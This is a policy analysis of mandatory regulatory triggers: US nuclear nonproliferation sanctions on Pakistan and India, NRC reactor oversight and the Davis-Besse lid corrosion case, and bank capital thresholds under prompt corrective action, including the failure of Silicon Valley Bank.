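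### Was the certificate false?

Reagan's 1987 certification may have been literally true. Even Adelman, who pressed hard for sanctions, asked him to delay the certification to keep up pressure. Officials inside the government argued mainly about whether to use it as leverage.

The word "possess" was ambiguous, because a country could have weapons-grade uranium and a bomb design and still arguably not possess a device if nobody had assembled one. Congress closed this gap for the Glenn sanctions when it rewrote them in 1994, adopting a definition that covered any device "whether assembled or disassembled".

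The second half of the certificate left even more room for interpretation. Reagan argued that aid was the most effective way to dissuade Pakistan from acquiring a bomb. On that reasoning, alarming news about Pakistan's programme could become a reason to continue the aid. In talking points for Congress, the State Department warned against a "hasty reaction" to the Pervez case because talks with Moscow on Afghanistan had reached a critical stage. The war in Afghanistan gave officials a reason to choose the lenient reading wherever the law allowed one, though the records do not show that it made them invent facts.

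President George H. W. Bush signed the last certificate on 5 October 1989. He did not sign one the next year, and the aid stopped. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that his administration had asked for $564 million in aid for 1991. Pressler told the Senate that Pakistan had also ordered 28 F-16 fighters that the United States could no longer deliver (Congressional Record, 1995).

Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so the cut-off did much less harm to American interests than it would have done earlier. That timing fits the view that concern about such harm had shaped the earlier findings, but it does not prove it, because Pakistan's programme had also advanced. *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), an archive's summary of a confidential diplomatic record, describes a later meeting in Islamabad about restoring the certificate. The Pakistanis claimed to have met two American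 conditions, on producing highly enriched uranium and converting it to metal. They said domestic politics prevented them from meeting the third, destroying their nuclear cores. A president would have found it far harder to certify Pakistan once it had bomb cores than in 1987.

State Department lawyers also decided that the law did not cover commercial arms sales, and these continued after the cut-off in October 1990. Senator Glenn told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he had learned of the sales from a reporter and considered them potential violations.

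### The tests of May 1998

The Glenn amendment worked quite differently when a president first used it, in May 1998. India announced three nuclear tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May, and President Clinton made the required finding and ordered sanctions the same day. Pakistan announced its first tests on 28 May, and Clinton ordered the same sanctions on 30 May. He could have delayed the sanctions by certifying that they would harm national security, which would also have opened a fast route through the Senate to a waiver, but he chose not to. Both governments had announced their tests publicly, so there was no room to dispute the findings.

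The sanctions on India came quickly, but they did not deter Pakistan, which tested after seeing them imposed. Its main reason was surely the Indian bomb, though it also had less to lose than in the 1980s, because earlier sanctions had already ended most American aid.

Congress soon began making exceptions. The Glenn amendment exempted food from several of its penalties, but it still banned the government credit that American farmers needed to sell wheat abroad. Congress exempted farm credit on 14 July, 45 days after Clinton had sanctioned Pakistan. Bidding closed the next day on a contract to supply Pakistan with 365,000 tonnes of wheat. That month American officials also announced that they would abstain on a possible International Monetary Fund loan to Pakistan. They considered this enough to satisfy a law that required them to "oppose" such loans.

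Two broader waivers followed, which the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat* (2000) lists as Brownback I and II. The first, in October 1998, let the president suspend most of the economic penalties for a year. The second, in October 1999, let him waive all the sanctions indefinitely, including the military ones, but any waiver under it would lapse if the country tested again. Clinton used both powers. On 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, President George W. Bush waived all the remaining nuclear sanctions. His administration had already been reviewing the sanctions in August, mainly to ease those on India, so the attacks do not fully explain his decision.

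A drafting flaw in the Glenn amendment made some retreat from the sanctions likely. The amendment had no provision for ending them, and neither country could undo a test, so good behaviour could bring no relief unless Congress changed the law. American farmers and exporters, meanwhile, bore part of the cost from the start. Grimmett cites a 1999 study by the US International Trade Commission that found relatively little overall impact on India and a more pronounced one on Pakistan, although the commission could not easily separate the effects of the sanctions from those of other economic events.

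### The cases nobody sees

The laws failed to stop the Pakistani and Indian weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, thinks such cases give the wrong impression of sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) agrees that sanctions have not halted weapons programmes already under way, but argues that since the late 1970s the credible threat of sanctions has deterred other states from starting them.

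A hypothetical example shows why this success would be hard to see. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb, and 15 of them depend heavily on American trade and protection. A credible threat of sanctions persuades those 15 never to begin. The other five begin anyway, suffer sanctions and carry on. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find that they failed in all five cases, although the threat prevented three-quarters of the programmes. This is a selection effect, because the threat keeps the governments most likely to give way out of the researcher's sample.

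But the researcher would find the same five failures if the other 15 governments had never wanted a bomb. Imposed sanctions alone cannot show whether the threat deterred those governments or they had no interest, so Miller also looked at states that received no sanctions. He analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. If the threat works, states that depend on the United States should have become less likely to pursue the bomb once the threat was credible. He reports this pattern in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), and concludes that deterrence by sanctions largely explains the decline in proliferation. Brown University's *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have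 done so since.

Pakistan and India are poor tests of this claim because the laws came too late to deter either from starting a programme. India had exploded a device before Congress passed the first of the three amendments, and Pakistan's programme also dated from the early 1970s. Miller adds that a credible threat of sanctions can sometimes stop an existing programme, if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely they were. Taiwan is one of his examples.

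Other scholars have received the argument well. In an International Security Studies Forum roundtable on Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on sanctions "convincing". But new weapons programmes are rare, so the statistics rest on few events. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gained members in the same period, and countries that sold nuclear equipment tightened their export rules, which may account for some of the effect attributed to sanctions. Comparing dependent states with others helps to rule out changes that affected all states equally, but it is less useful for ruling out pressures that fell mainly on America's friends, such as private warnings or promises of military protection.

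Miller's evidence is also stronger on credible threats than on automatic ones. He dates the change to a period when Congress passed the laws and Washington began to impose sanctions regularly, so it is hard to separate the effect of a mandatory clause from that of a determined president. Pakistan's exemption in the 1980s should have shown other governments that Washington could make exceptions. Perhaps it did little to weaken the threat because few of them could expect to become as useful to Washington as Pakistan was during the Afghan war.

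Deterring a first step also requires a different sanctions design from reversing a later one. To keep such sanctions useful, Miller (2019) urged American officials to provide prompt and meaningful relief when a government agrees to a bargain. The Glenn amendment promised no relief, and under the Pressler amendment, Pakistan would have had to give up its bomb cores before aid could resume.

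## Safety thresholds at American nuclear power plants

American rules for nuclear power plants act much earlier and in smaller steps than the Glenn amendment, which did nothing until a country had a bomb and then imposed nearly every penalty at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, uses two sets of triggers. First, when safety equipment fails, limits in the plant's licence start a countdown to shutdown. Second, under the Reactor Oversight Process, in use since 2000, the NRC rates each plant's performance and sends more inspectors as the ratings get worse.

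### The countdown in the licence

A reactor needs electricity even after it stops, because the fuel keeps giving off heat and pumps must keep water moving over it. If power from the grid fails, emergency diesel generators take over. Each reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be ready while the reactor runs and how long operators have to repair it if it fails.

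A licence page published by the NRC sets out what operators must do when one diesel generator fails. Within 24 hours, they must either rule out a shared fault that could disable the other generator or test that generator. They have seven days to repair the failed one. Under standard licence wording, if they miss that deadline, they must stop the chain reaction within six hours of the deadline and bring the reactor to cold shutdown within 36 hours of it.

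With both generators out, operators have only two hours before they must begin shutting down. One reason the NRC gives for not requiring an immediate shutdown is that losing a large power station can destabilise the grid, which could cut off the plant's outside power just when it has no generators to replace it.

The page on the single generator also sets an outer limit of 14 days, so that operators cannot keep running the plant through a series of overlapping failures, each with its own new deadline. A temporary note, which the NRC approved in advance, allows 14 days instead of seven if the generator is unavailable only because workers are cleaning its fuel storage tank.

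The default is strong because it applies even if nobody at the NRC has found that the plant is dangerous. A reactor about to break a licence limit can still receive a waiver, called a Notice of Enforcement Discretion. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation*, a set of slides critical of the NRC, concedes that this waiver requires a formal, reasoned analysis but objects that the agency tolerates other breaches without one.

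### Colours and columns

Before 2000 the NRC graded each plant about once every two years. A poor grade could put a plant on a Watch List, which led to little except observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on that list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC now rates every reactor each quarter and must respond to a poor rating. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC, considers the new process an improvement.

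The ratings combine 17 performance indicators reported by plant owners, such as unplanned changes in power and leakage of cooling water, with findings from NRC inspectors. Each indicator and finding gets a colour. For a finding about reactor safety, the colour normally depends on how much the problem increased the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year |
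|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose inspectors discover that a pump has been broken for three months, and that a plant without it runs an extra risk of 20 in a million per year. Averaged over the year, the added risk is a quarter of that, or 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If the pump had been broken for nine months, the added risk would be 15 in a million and the finding would be yellow. The NRC uses other criteria for matters such as emergency planning, where this calculation makes little sense.

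The colours determine the plant's place in a table called the Action Matrix. In simplified form, it works as follows.

| Column | Usual reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white ratings | Extra inspection of the problem and its cause |
| 3 | A yellow rating, or several white ones in one area of safety | Broader extra inspection |
| 4 | A red rating, or repeated or multiple serious problems | Extensive inspection of the plant and its management, possibly with orders |
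| 5 | The NRC judges performance unacceptable | Shutdown |

Regional staff handle reactors in Columns 2 and 3, and headquarters gets involved in Columns 4 and 5, according to *Reactor Performance* (Lochbaum, 2024), which records every reactor's placement since 2000. An archived NRC summary shows that a red finding from late 2010 put the Browns Ferry 1 reactor in Alabama in Column 4. The reactor was back in Column 2 by early 2017, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*.

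The NRC's ladder of responses resembles the one bank regulators use for capital. The early steps are mild and follow from the colours, but no number puts a reactor in Column 5, the most severe step. That requires the NRC to decide that performance is unacceptable. By 2004 the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down in its 28-year history. That was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, in 1987, after the NRC found control-room staff asleep.

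### Green ratings at Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had only green ratings from the start of the new process until March 2002, when its owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The fullest account is *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in tubes that passed through the lid, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining remained there, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. Workers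 found the hole by chance while repairing a tube, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

The plant had an indicator for leaks, but its threshold was far too high. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources, a limit set in 1973 based on the best measuring technology then available. FirstEnergy later estimated the leak that caused the hole at 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit. Unidentified leakage had been about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until 1998, but after a repair in 1999 it stayed between 0.15 and 0.25. A rule triggered by the increase might have caught the problem, but the NRC compared the figure only with the limit.

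There were other signs. Staff had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and FirstEnergy came to treat this as routine maintenance. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times and collected rust. Inspectors knew about much of this but did not see what it meant. From 2000 the new process also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, and since the leakage was below the limit, inspectors stopped including these signs.

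The good ratings made the problem harder to find, because the NRC gave less attention to plants it considered good performers. Its regional office was also short of staff and busy with more troubled plants. GAO was not sure that filling the vacancies would have helped, because inspectors could check only a small share of what happened at a plant.

### The shutdown order that the NRC never issued

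In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several tubes in its reactor lids. Such a crack could let a tube break off and shoot out, leaving a hole in the lid. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the end of March 2002.

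Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel and its connections, and required a shutdown within 36 hours of finding any. The NRC believed that Davis-Besse was probably leaking, since all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had leaked. But the agency thought it needed direct proof of a leak to apply the rule, and nobody could get that proof without first shutting down the reactor, a problem GAO called a Catch-22.

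The staff therefore drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be hazardous, and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. About a week later FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February and to take several precautions until then, and the NRC accepted within days. One NRC official dismissed the precautions as "window dressing". The staff did value a promise to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a tube broke, but learned after the decision that this person would have other duties.

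The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, criticised the decision to delay the shutdown in December 2002. *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve 2003) reproduces his five findings. Bell concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it had informally come to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The official who forwarded the order told investigators that he had never intended to issue it. Bell also found that the staff had not fully understood FirstEnergy's precautions or documented the reasons for the decision.

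He also found that the NRC had chosen the 31 December deadline without any scientific analysis, because it gave owners a practical five months to prepare. When others asked why 31 December was safer than 1 January, the staff had no good answer. Few thresholds could be justified that precisely, because the risk seldom changes much from one day to the next. A regulator who has to justify the exact threshold each time will keep granting short extensions.

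Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, replied that four of the findings were unjustified and accepted the fifth only in part. He pointed out that the August request had expressly allowed owners to justify a later date. The tube cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and nobody at the NRC had known about the hole. He also said that only an order based on a breach of the leakage rule required absolute proof, and that the staff had drafted their order on other grounds.

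Meserve was right that finding the hole later does not prove the decision unreasonable. He was less convincing when he relied on the staff's unanimous view that there was no significant safety concern. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent*, Long says he was one of three staff members who voted to issue the order, and complains that others misrepresented his disagreement.

The NRC's own risk estimates also gave it reason to hesitate. It estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a tube would fail and cause a serious loss of cooling water, and a chance of about 1 in 370 that this would damage the core. Together, these put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 18,500 per year. GAO notes that the NRC would generally refuse a permanent licence change that added more than 1 in 100,000 to this annual risk. For the seven extra weeks, the agency calculated an added risk of about 1 in 200,000,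 ten times the level its guidance suggested for temporarily relaxing a licence limit. Officials replied that the delay was short and that they had accepted higher risks elsewhere. GAO's consultants considered the 1 in 200,000 estimate too low, because it ignored corrosion, and too uncertain to be of much use.

GAO objected to how the NRC had made the decision, using guidance meant for licence changes and keeping few records, but did not condemn the decision itself, given what the agency knew at the time. The NRC did not give its reasons in writing until a year after the decision. GAO found no documents that supported or refuted Bell on whether money had driven the delay.

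No accident occurred during the delay, but the plant stayed closed for two years, and the shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC ordered more thorough inspections of reactor lids and trained its staff to recognise acid corrosion. It rejected GAO's advice to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, saying its existing guidance was sufficient. It also declined to develop a way to assess safety culture, the priority that a plant's managers and staff give to safety, because it said this would come too close to managing the plant. In 2006, however, the NRC added safety culture to its assessments.

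### Does green mean safe?

Most reactors are in Column 1 most of the time, which the NRC takes as evidence that plants are running well. But the record would look the same if the indicators were too insensitive to detect trouble, as they were at Davis-Besse. One plant cannot establish how common this problem is, but it shows that green ratings are weak evidence about a danger that none of the indicators was designed to measure.

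The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) has criticised what happens after the NRC finds a problem. In its review of the first decade, it found that nearly 20 percent of operating reactors had spent at least 40 percent of the period in what it called the "penalty box". In those cases the trigger had fired, but the response had not quickly restored good performance. The group counted Palo Verde in Arizona as a success, despite the plant's long spell of poor ratings. It viewed the early warnings more favourably, since a white indicator can draw attention to declining performance before the decline adds much risk.

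The design leads to disputes over colour because a worse colour brings more inspections and bad publicity, and often depends on a risk estimate that engineers can reasonably contest. Companies can challenge a preliminary rating before the NRC makes it final, which protects them from mistakes but takes time. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, complained that more than nine months after the damage at Davis-Besse was discovered, the NRC had still not assigned it a colour.

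### Fewer inspections from 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to revise the oversight process and reduce "unnecessary burdens". In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had already pressed for greater efficiency. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved changes that, together with earlier ones, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). They also approved cutting security inspections by about 50 percent, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026).

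The NRC argues that plants have improved since 2000 and that some inspections take many hours but find very little. Inspectors based at the plants will take over some work from visiting regional teams, and some inspections will take place remotely. The agency will drop certain procedures and move their most important parts into others, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). It will also document fewer findings of very low significance.

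The NRC paper states that the staff's proposal dealt only with routine inspections and the test for which findings to document, so it did not change the colour bands or the Action Matrix. But a trigger can become weaker even if its threshold stays the same. If inspections are less frequent, a plant may stay green because inspectors have not found a problem.

Davis-Besse gives some reason for concern about the new cuts. Inspection hours across the industry fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001, when the hole was probably forming. In 2000 the NRC also dropped its rarely used procedure for checking corrosion programmes. But inspectors had seen rust and acid at the plant without recognising the danger, so more hours alone might not have prevented the damage. The effect of the new cuts will depend on which inspections disappear and whether the remaining inspectors know what to look for.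 The NRC's commissioners told the staff to assess the combined effect of these and other regulatory changes, with a target date of December 2028. By then plants will have operated under the reduced programme for more than two years.

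## Capital triggers for failing banks

Regulators can close an American bank because its capital has fallen below a set level, whereas no numerical measure can put an American nuclear reactor in the NRC's shutdown column. Under a 1991 law known as prompt corrective action, regulators sort banks into five categories by how much capital they hold. They restrict a bank more tightly as it falls through the categories and must generally close it within 90 days of its reaching the lowest.

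Congress passed the law after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators had let many savings institutions stay open although they owed more than they owned. Deposit insurance made this delay dangerous. Suppose an institution has assets of $95 million and owes depositors $100 million. Its owners have nothing left to lose, so a gamble that might gain or lose $10 million appeals to them. If it succeeds, their shares regain value, and if it fails, the insurance fund bears the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to object. The regulator may also prefer to wait, because the institution might recover and closing it means announcing a failure. Bankers who expect this leniency will take more risk from the start, like Kydland and Prescott's builders on the flood plain.

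The law's stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs that fund and finances it mostly with money it collects from banks.

### The five categories

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at the values in its books and paid its debts. A bank with $100 million in loans and $92 million in deposits and other debts has $8 million in capital, and it can lose that much before its depositors' money is at risk.

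The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The other main ratios divide it by risk-weighted assets, where an ordinary business loan counts in full and a safe government bond counts for little or nothing. These risk-based ratios differ in what counts as capital. Common equity tier 1 consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits, tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital also includes certain loss reserves and long-term debts that rank behind deposits.

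The table combines the rules reproduced by BankersOnline and LegalFix with the minimum ratios in eCFR's *Minimum capital requirements*.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
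| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet all four ratios to be in either of the top two categories. Tangible equity leaves out assets such as goodwill, which a failing bank could not sell.

The first restrictions are mild. A bank that is only adequately capitalised faces limits on accepting brokered deposits, which intermediaries place with banks that pay high interest. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalised.

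An undercapitalised bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank may not increase its total assets, and it generally cannot open branches or buy other companies. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to 5 percent of the bank's assets. If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, the regulator must take at least one further step from a list that includes forcing the bank to sell shares, merge, shrink or dismiss its managers.

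The 90-day rule for critically undercapitalised banks can be waived only if the bank's main regulator and the FDIC both agree and document why another course would better serve the law's purpose. The NRC, by contrast, documented its reasons for the Davis-Besse delay only afterwards.

### One bank's way down

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million in total assets, $800 million in risk-weighted assets and $84 million in capital, all of it common equity. Its business loans then go bad, and each loss reduces its capital and both asset totals by the same amount.

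| Losses so far ($ million) | Capital left ($ million) | Capital / risk-weighted assets | Capital / total assets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 10.5% | 8.4% | Well capitalised |
| 12 | 72 | 9.1% | 7.3% | Adequately capitalised |
| 26 | 58 | 7.5% | 6.0% | Undercapitalised |
| 40 | 44 | 5.8% | 4.6% | Significantly undercapitalised |
| 66 | 18 | 2.5% | 1.9% | Critically undercapitalised |

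Losses of less than 7 percent of its assets take the bank from the top category to the bottom. In principle, regulators then close it while it still has $18 million in capital, and the insurance fund loses nothing. But the table includes only losses the bank has entered in its books. If managers are slow to admit that borrowers will not repay, the bank can look well capitalised when it is already insolvent.

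### Calm years, then 569 banks in trouble

The law seemed to work at first. *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (Aggarwal and Jacques, 2001) estimated changes in capital and risk together, because a bank can offset a higher capital ratio by making riskier loans. It found that banks raised their capital ratios in the 1990s without a matching increase in credit risk. Congress wanted this anticipation effect, and FDIC officials have also observed that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. However, new international capital standards arrived at about the same time and the economy was growing, so the law was not the only influence.

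Bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to four in 2004, so the closure rule was rarely applied until the financial crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), the main study of what happened then, tracked every bank that fell into one of the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010.

Of the 569 such banks, 270 failed. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the FDIC's list of problem banks when the study period ended, and 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund, many through mergers. Only 30, about one in 19, were open and out of trouble. A further 25 banks failed without ever appearing in the bottom three categories.

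All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. After allowing for differences in the banks' finances, GAO estimated that going through the process reduced losses by one to three percentage points, an effect small enough to be due to chance.

Those losses show how little protection the 2 percent threshold gave. At the median loss as a share of assets, the invented bank would have cost the fund about $259 million, although its books still showed $18 million in capital. Regulators have kept the threshold at 2 percent, the lowest figure the law allows. Raising it to the legal maximum, currently 2.6 percent (65 percent of the minimum leverage ratio), would hardly have helped.

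Capital is a lagging indicator because borrowers miss payments before a bank writes off their loans. GAO found that bad loans, weak earnings, too few assets that could be sold quickly and heavy lending to one sector all helped predict failure one to two years ahead. A one-standard-deviation increase in bad loans raised a bank's chance of failing within a year from about 2.8 to 7.8 percent. In early 2008, a model using several such signs estimated an average failure risk of about 20 percent for banks that later bypassed the capital triggers, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks.

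Regulators had often noticed the trouble before a bank failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 percent had been on a regulator's watch list within two years of failure, and the median bank on those lists had been there for 631 days. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days before failure. Regulators acted faster in later failures, where that share fell to about 22 percent.

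The graded steps also gave less time than their designers intended. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, and 40 percent of those that went through the process skipped the first of the bottom three capital categories. Requiring a recovery plan within 45 days is of little use when a bank will fail within months.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve objected that GAO's results depended on the period it had chosen. The Federal Reserve said that limited access to capital, more than the law, made it hard for troubled banks to recover. GAO replied that periods of distress are when the law matters most. The agencies' stronger argument was that the loss figures miss some of the law's effects. The thresholds helped state regulators close banks despite pressure to wait, and the 90 days gave potential buyers time to inspect a bank's assets, which led to higher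 bids. GAO also could not count banks that raised capital early because they feared the thresholds, which is the same selection effect that Miller described in sanctions.

The rule was less firm for the largest banks. Regulators used emergency powers to support some of them, including Citigroup, because they feared a failure would damage confidence in the whole system. Thirteen institutions that received such help stayed open, so GAO left them out of its analysis. If closing a bank would cause a wider crisis, regulators will look for a way to avoid it, whatever the bank's capital category.

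### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology companies, was in the top capital category until a run caused it to fail in March 2023. On 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds. The next day its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and on 10 March the state regulator closed it.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that SVB's parent company had a common equity ratio of 12 percent at the end of 2022. That was above the average for banks of its size and almost twice the 6.5 percent required for the top category. Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days after SVB, had a ratio of 10 percent.

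SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4 percent. But accounting rules generally let a bank that intends to hold a bond until it matures keep valuing it at roughly what it paid. By the end of 2022, SVB's unrecorded losses on bonds it valued this way were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its shareholders' whole stake. Risk weights did not capture the problem either, because they mainly measure the risk that a borrower won't repay, and the issuers of these bonds were very likely to repay.

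Most of SVB's deposits exceeded the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money once they doubted the bank. SVB could wait for its bonds to mature only if customers kept their deposits there.

The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal regulator, had seen many of the weaknesses. In 2021 its examiners found "foundational shortcomings" in the bank's tests of whether it could survive a loss of funding. Officials told GAO that SVB had three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group. The Federal Reserve lowered the bank's rating in June 2022, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), and began preparing an informal enforcement action that summer. The action was still unfinished when SVB failed. At Signature, the FDIC asked in 2018 for better planning against a loss of funding, and the request was still open five years later. The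 FDIC took its first enforcement action the day before the bank closed.

The two failures' estimated cost to the insurance fund was $22.5 billion in March 2024. A second report, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (November 2024), put the net loss at $3.2 billion.

### Three decades of proposals for earlier triggers

Since 1991, GAO has argued for a "tripwire" approach that would also require regulators to act on warning signs other than capital, such as bad loans, falling earnings or poor management. The 1991 law partly adopted the idea by telling regulators to set numerical standards for asset quality and earnings. In 1994, before a crisis had tested those standards, Congress dropped the numerical requirement and let regulators issue guidelines instead. Regulators have seldom used the powers that remained. FDIC officials could point to only three uses between January 2018 and early 2024, and the Federal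 Reserve told GAO it had not used the power to escalate concerns.

After the financial crisis, Congress tried again with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act ordered the Federal Reserve to write rules by January 2012 for early intervention at large financial companies, using forward-looking measures as well as capital. The Federal Reserve proposed a rule but never finished it, and officials later told GAO that it was not a priority because other rules covered many of the same risks. Nothing took effect automatically when the deadline passed, so no rule was in place.

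GAO's survey for the 2011 study found that 23 of 29 specialists wanted to modify prompt corrective action, and 18 thought another trigger would improve it. The regulators set up a working group in response but decided not to ask Congress for new triggers. In 2024 GAO took the proposal to Congress directly. Congress had not acted by February 2026, and in August 2026 the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures for moving from a warning to an enforcement action, according to GAO.

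Regulators have substantive arguments for discretion. FDIC officials accepted that new triggers could help banks avoid the mistakes of 2023, but warned that the next crisis may have different warning signs. In the 1990s, regulators tried to build loan concentration into the capital rules but gave up because they could not measure it reliably. The Federal Reserve argues that examiners need room to judge each bank, especially when the risks are new.

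Some indicators also change behaviour in unwanted ways. Banks hold cash and easily sold assets for emergencies, but if using them triggered a penalty, a bank might hold on to them when it needed them. If a trigger were based on market prices, traders who knew what would follow might try to push the price across the threshold. Depositors who expect a trigger to fire may withdraw their money before it does.

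False alarms are another problem. Suppose 28 of 1,000 banks will fail within a year, about the rate in GAO's crisis data, and a trigger flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of the rest. It would flag about 22 failing banks and 97 healthy ones. In a calm year with one failure per 1,000 banks, more than 99 percent of the flagged banks would be healthy. Such a trigger looks wasteful in calm years, which may help explain why Congress weakened the standards in 1994.

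These objections are strong when the response to one early sign is to close a bank or halt its lending, but much weaker when the response would do little harm if the alarm were false. For example, a rule could require a regulator to issue a formal order when a bank leaves a serious problem uncorrected from one examination to the next. No one would have to predict the cause of the next crisis, because examiners would still decide what counted as a problem. The rule would only stop them from repeating the same warning for years.

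Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider stronger action when a serious concern remains uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to give written reasons if they decide against it. The FDIC told GAO that it planned to make escalation the expected course. Under this guidance, examiners would have had to consider action against Signature as early as 2019. But internal guidance is easier to change than a statute, and a formal order would not necessarily have saved Signature or SVB. SVB needed new capital or more stable deposits, and might not have found either even with an extra year.

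### Staying just below a size threshold

Many American banking rules apply only to banks above a certain size. In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the level at which a banking group automatically faces stricter federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could choose which standards to apply to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. SVB, with $209 billion, was in this range. Under the rules that followed, it did not face the full requirement to hold easily sold assets against a sudden loss of deposits, and it could leave many unrealised bond losses out of its regulatory capital.

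Size thresholds give banks a reason to stop growing. Suppose crossing a $50 billion threshold costs a bank $30 million a year in compliance, and each extra billion in assets earns it $10 million a year. A bank with $49.9 billion gains nothing by crossing unless it expects to grow by more than about $3 billion. If many banks make this calculation, unusually many will be just below the threshold and few just above it.

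Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used this pattern to estimate what the Dodd-Frank rules cost banks. A bank that gives up a lot of profitable growth to stay below a threshold must consider the rules above it expensive. The paper found clear distortions in the distribution of bank sizes and substantial costs, though much lower ones than banks reported. The exact figures depend on its model of how banks choose their size. The bunching itself is good evidence that banks watch the thresholds, and an AI law that applies above a set amount of computing power could encourage developers to do the same.

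Bunching just below a size threshold matters most if size is a poor guide to danger. A bank that stops growing at $49.9 billion avoids the stricter rules without becoming safer. A bank that grows as fast as SVB, whose assets almost tripled between 2019 and 2021, can become dangerous while still below the threshold.

### The proposals of 2026

On 19 March 2026, the three federal bank regulators proposed changes to how banks calculate their capital ratios. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects the changes to modestly reduce total capital in the banking system but leave it well above its level before the financial crisis. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) puts the reduction at 5.2 percent for large regional banks and 7.8 percent for community banks. Public comment closed on 18 June.

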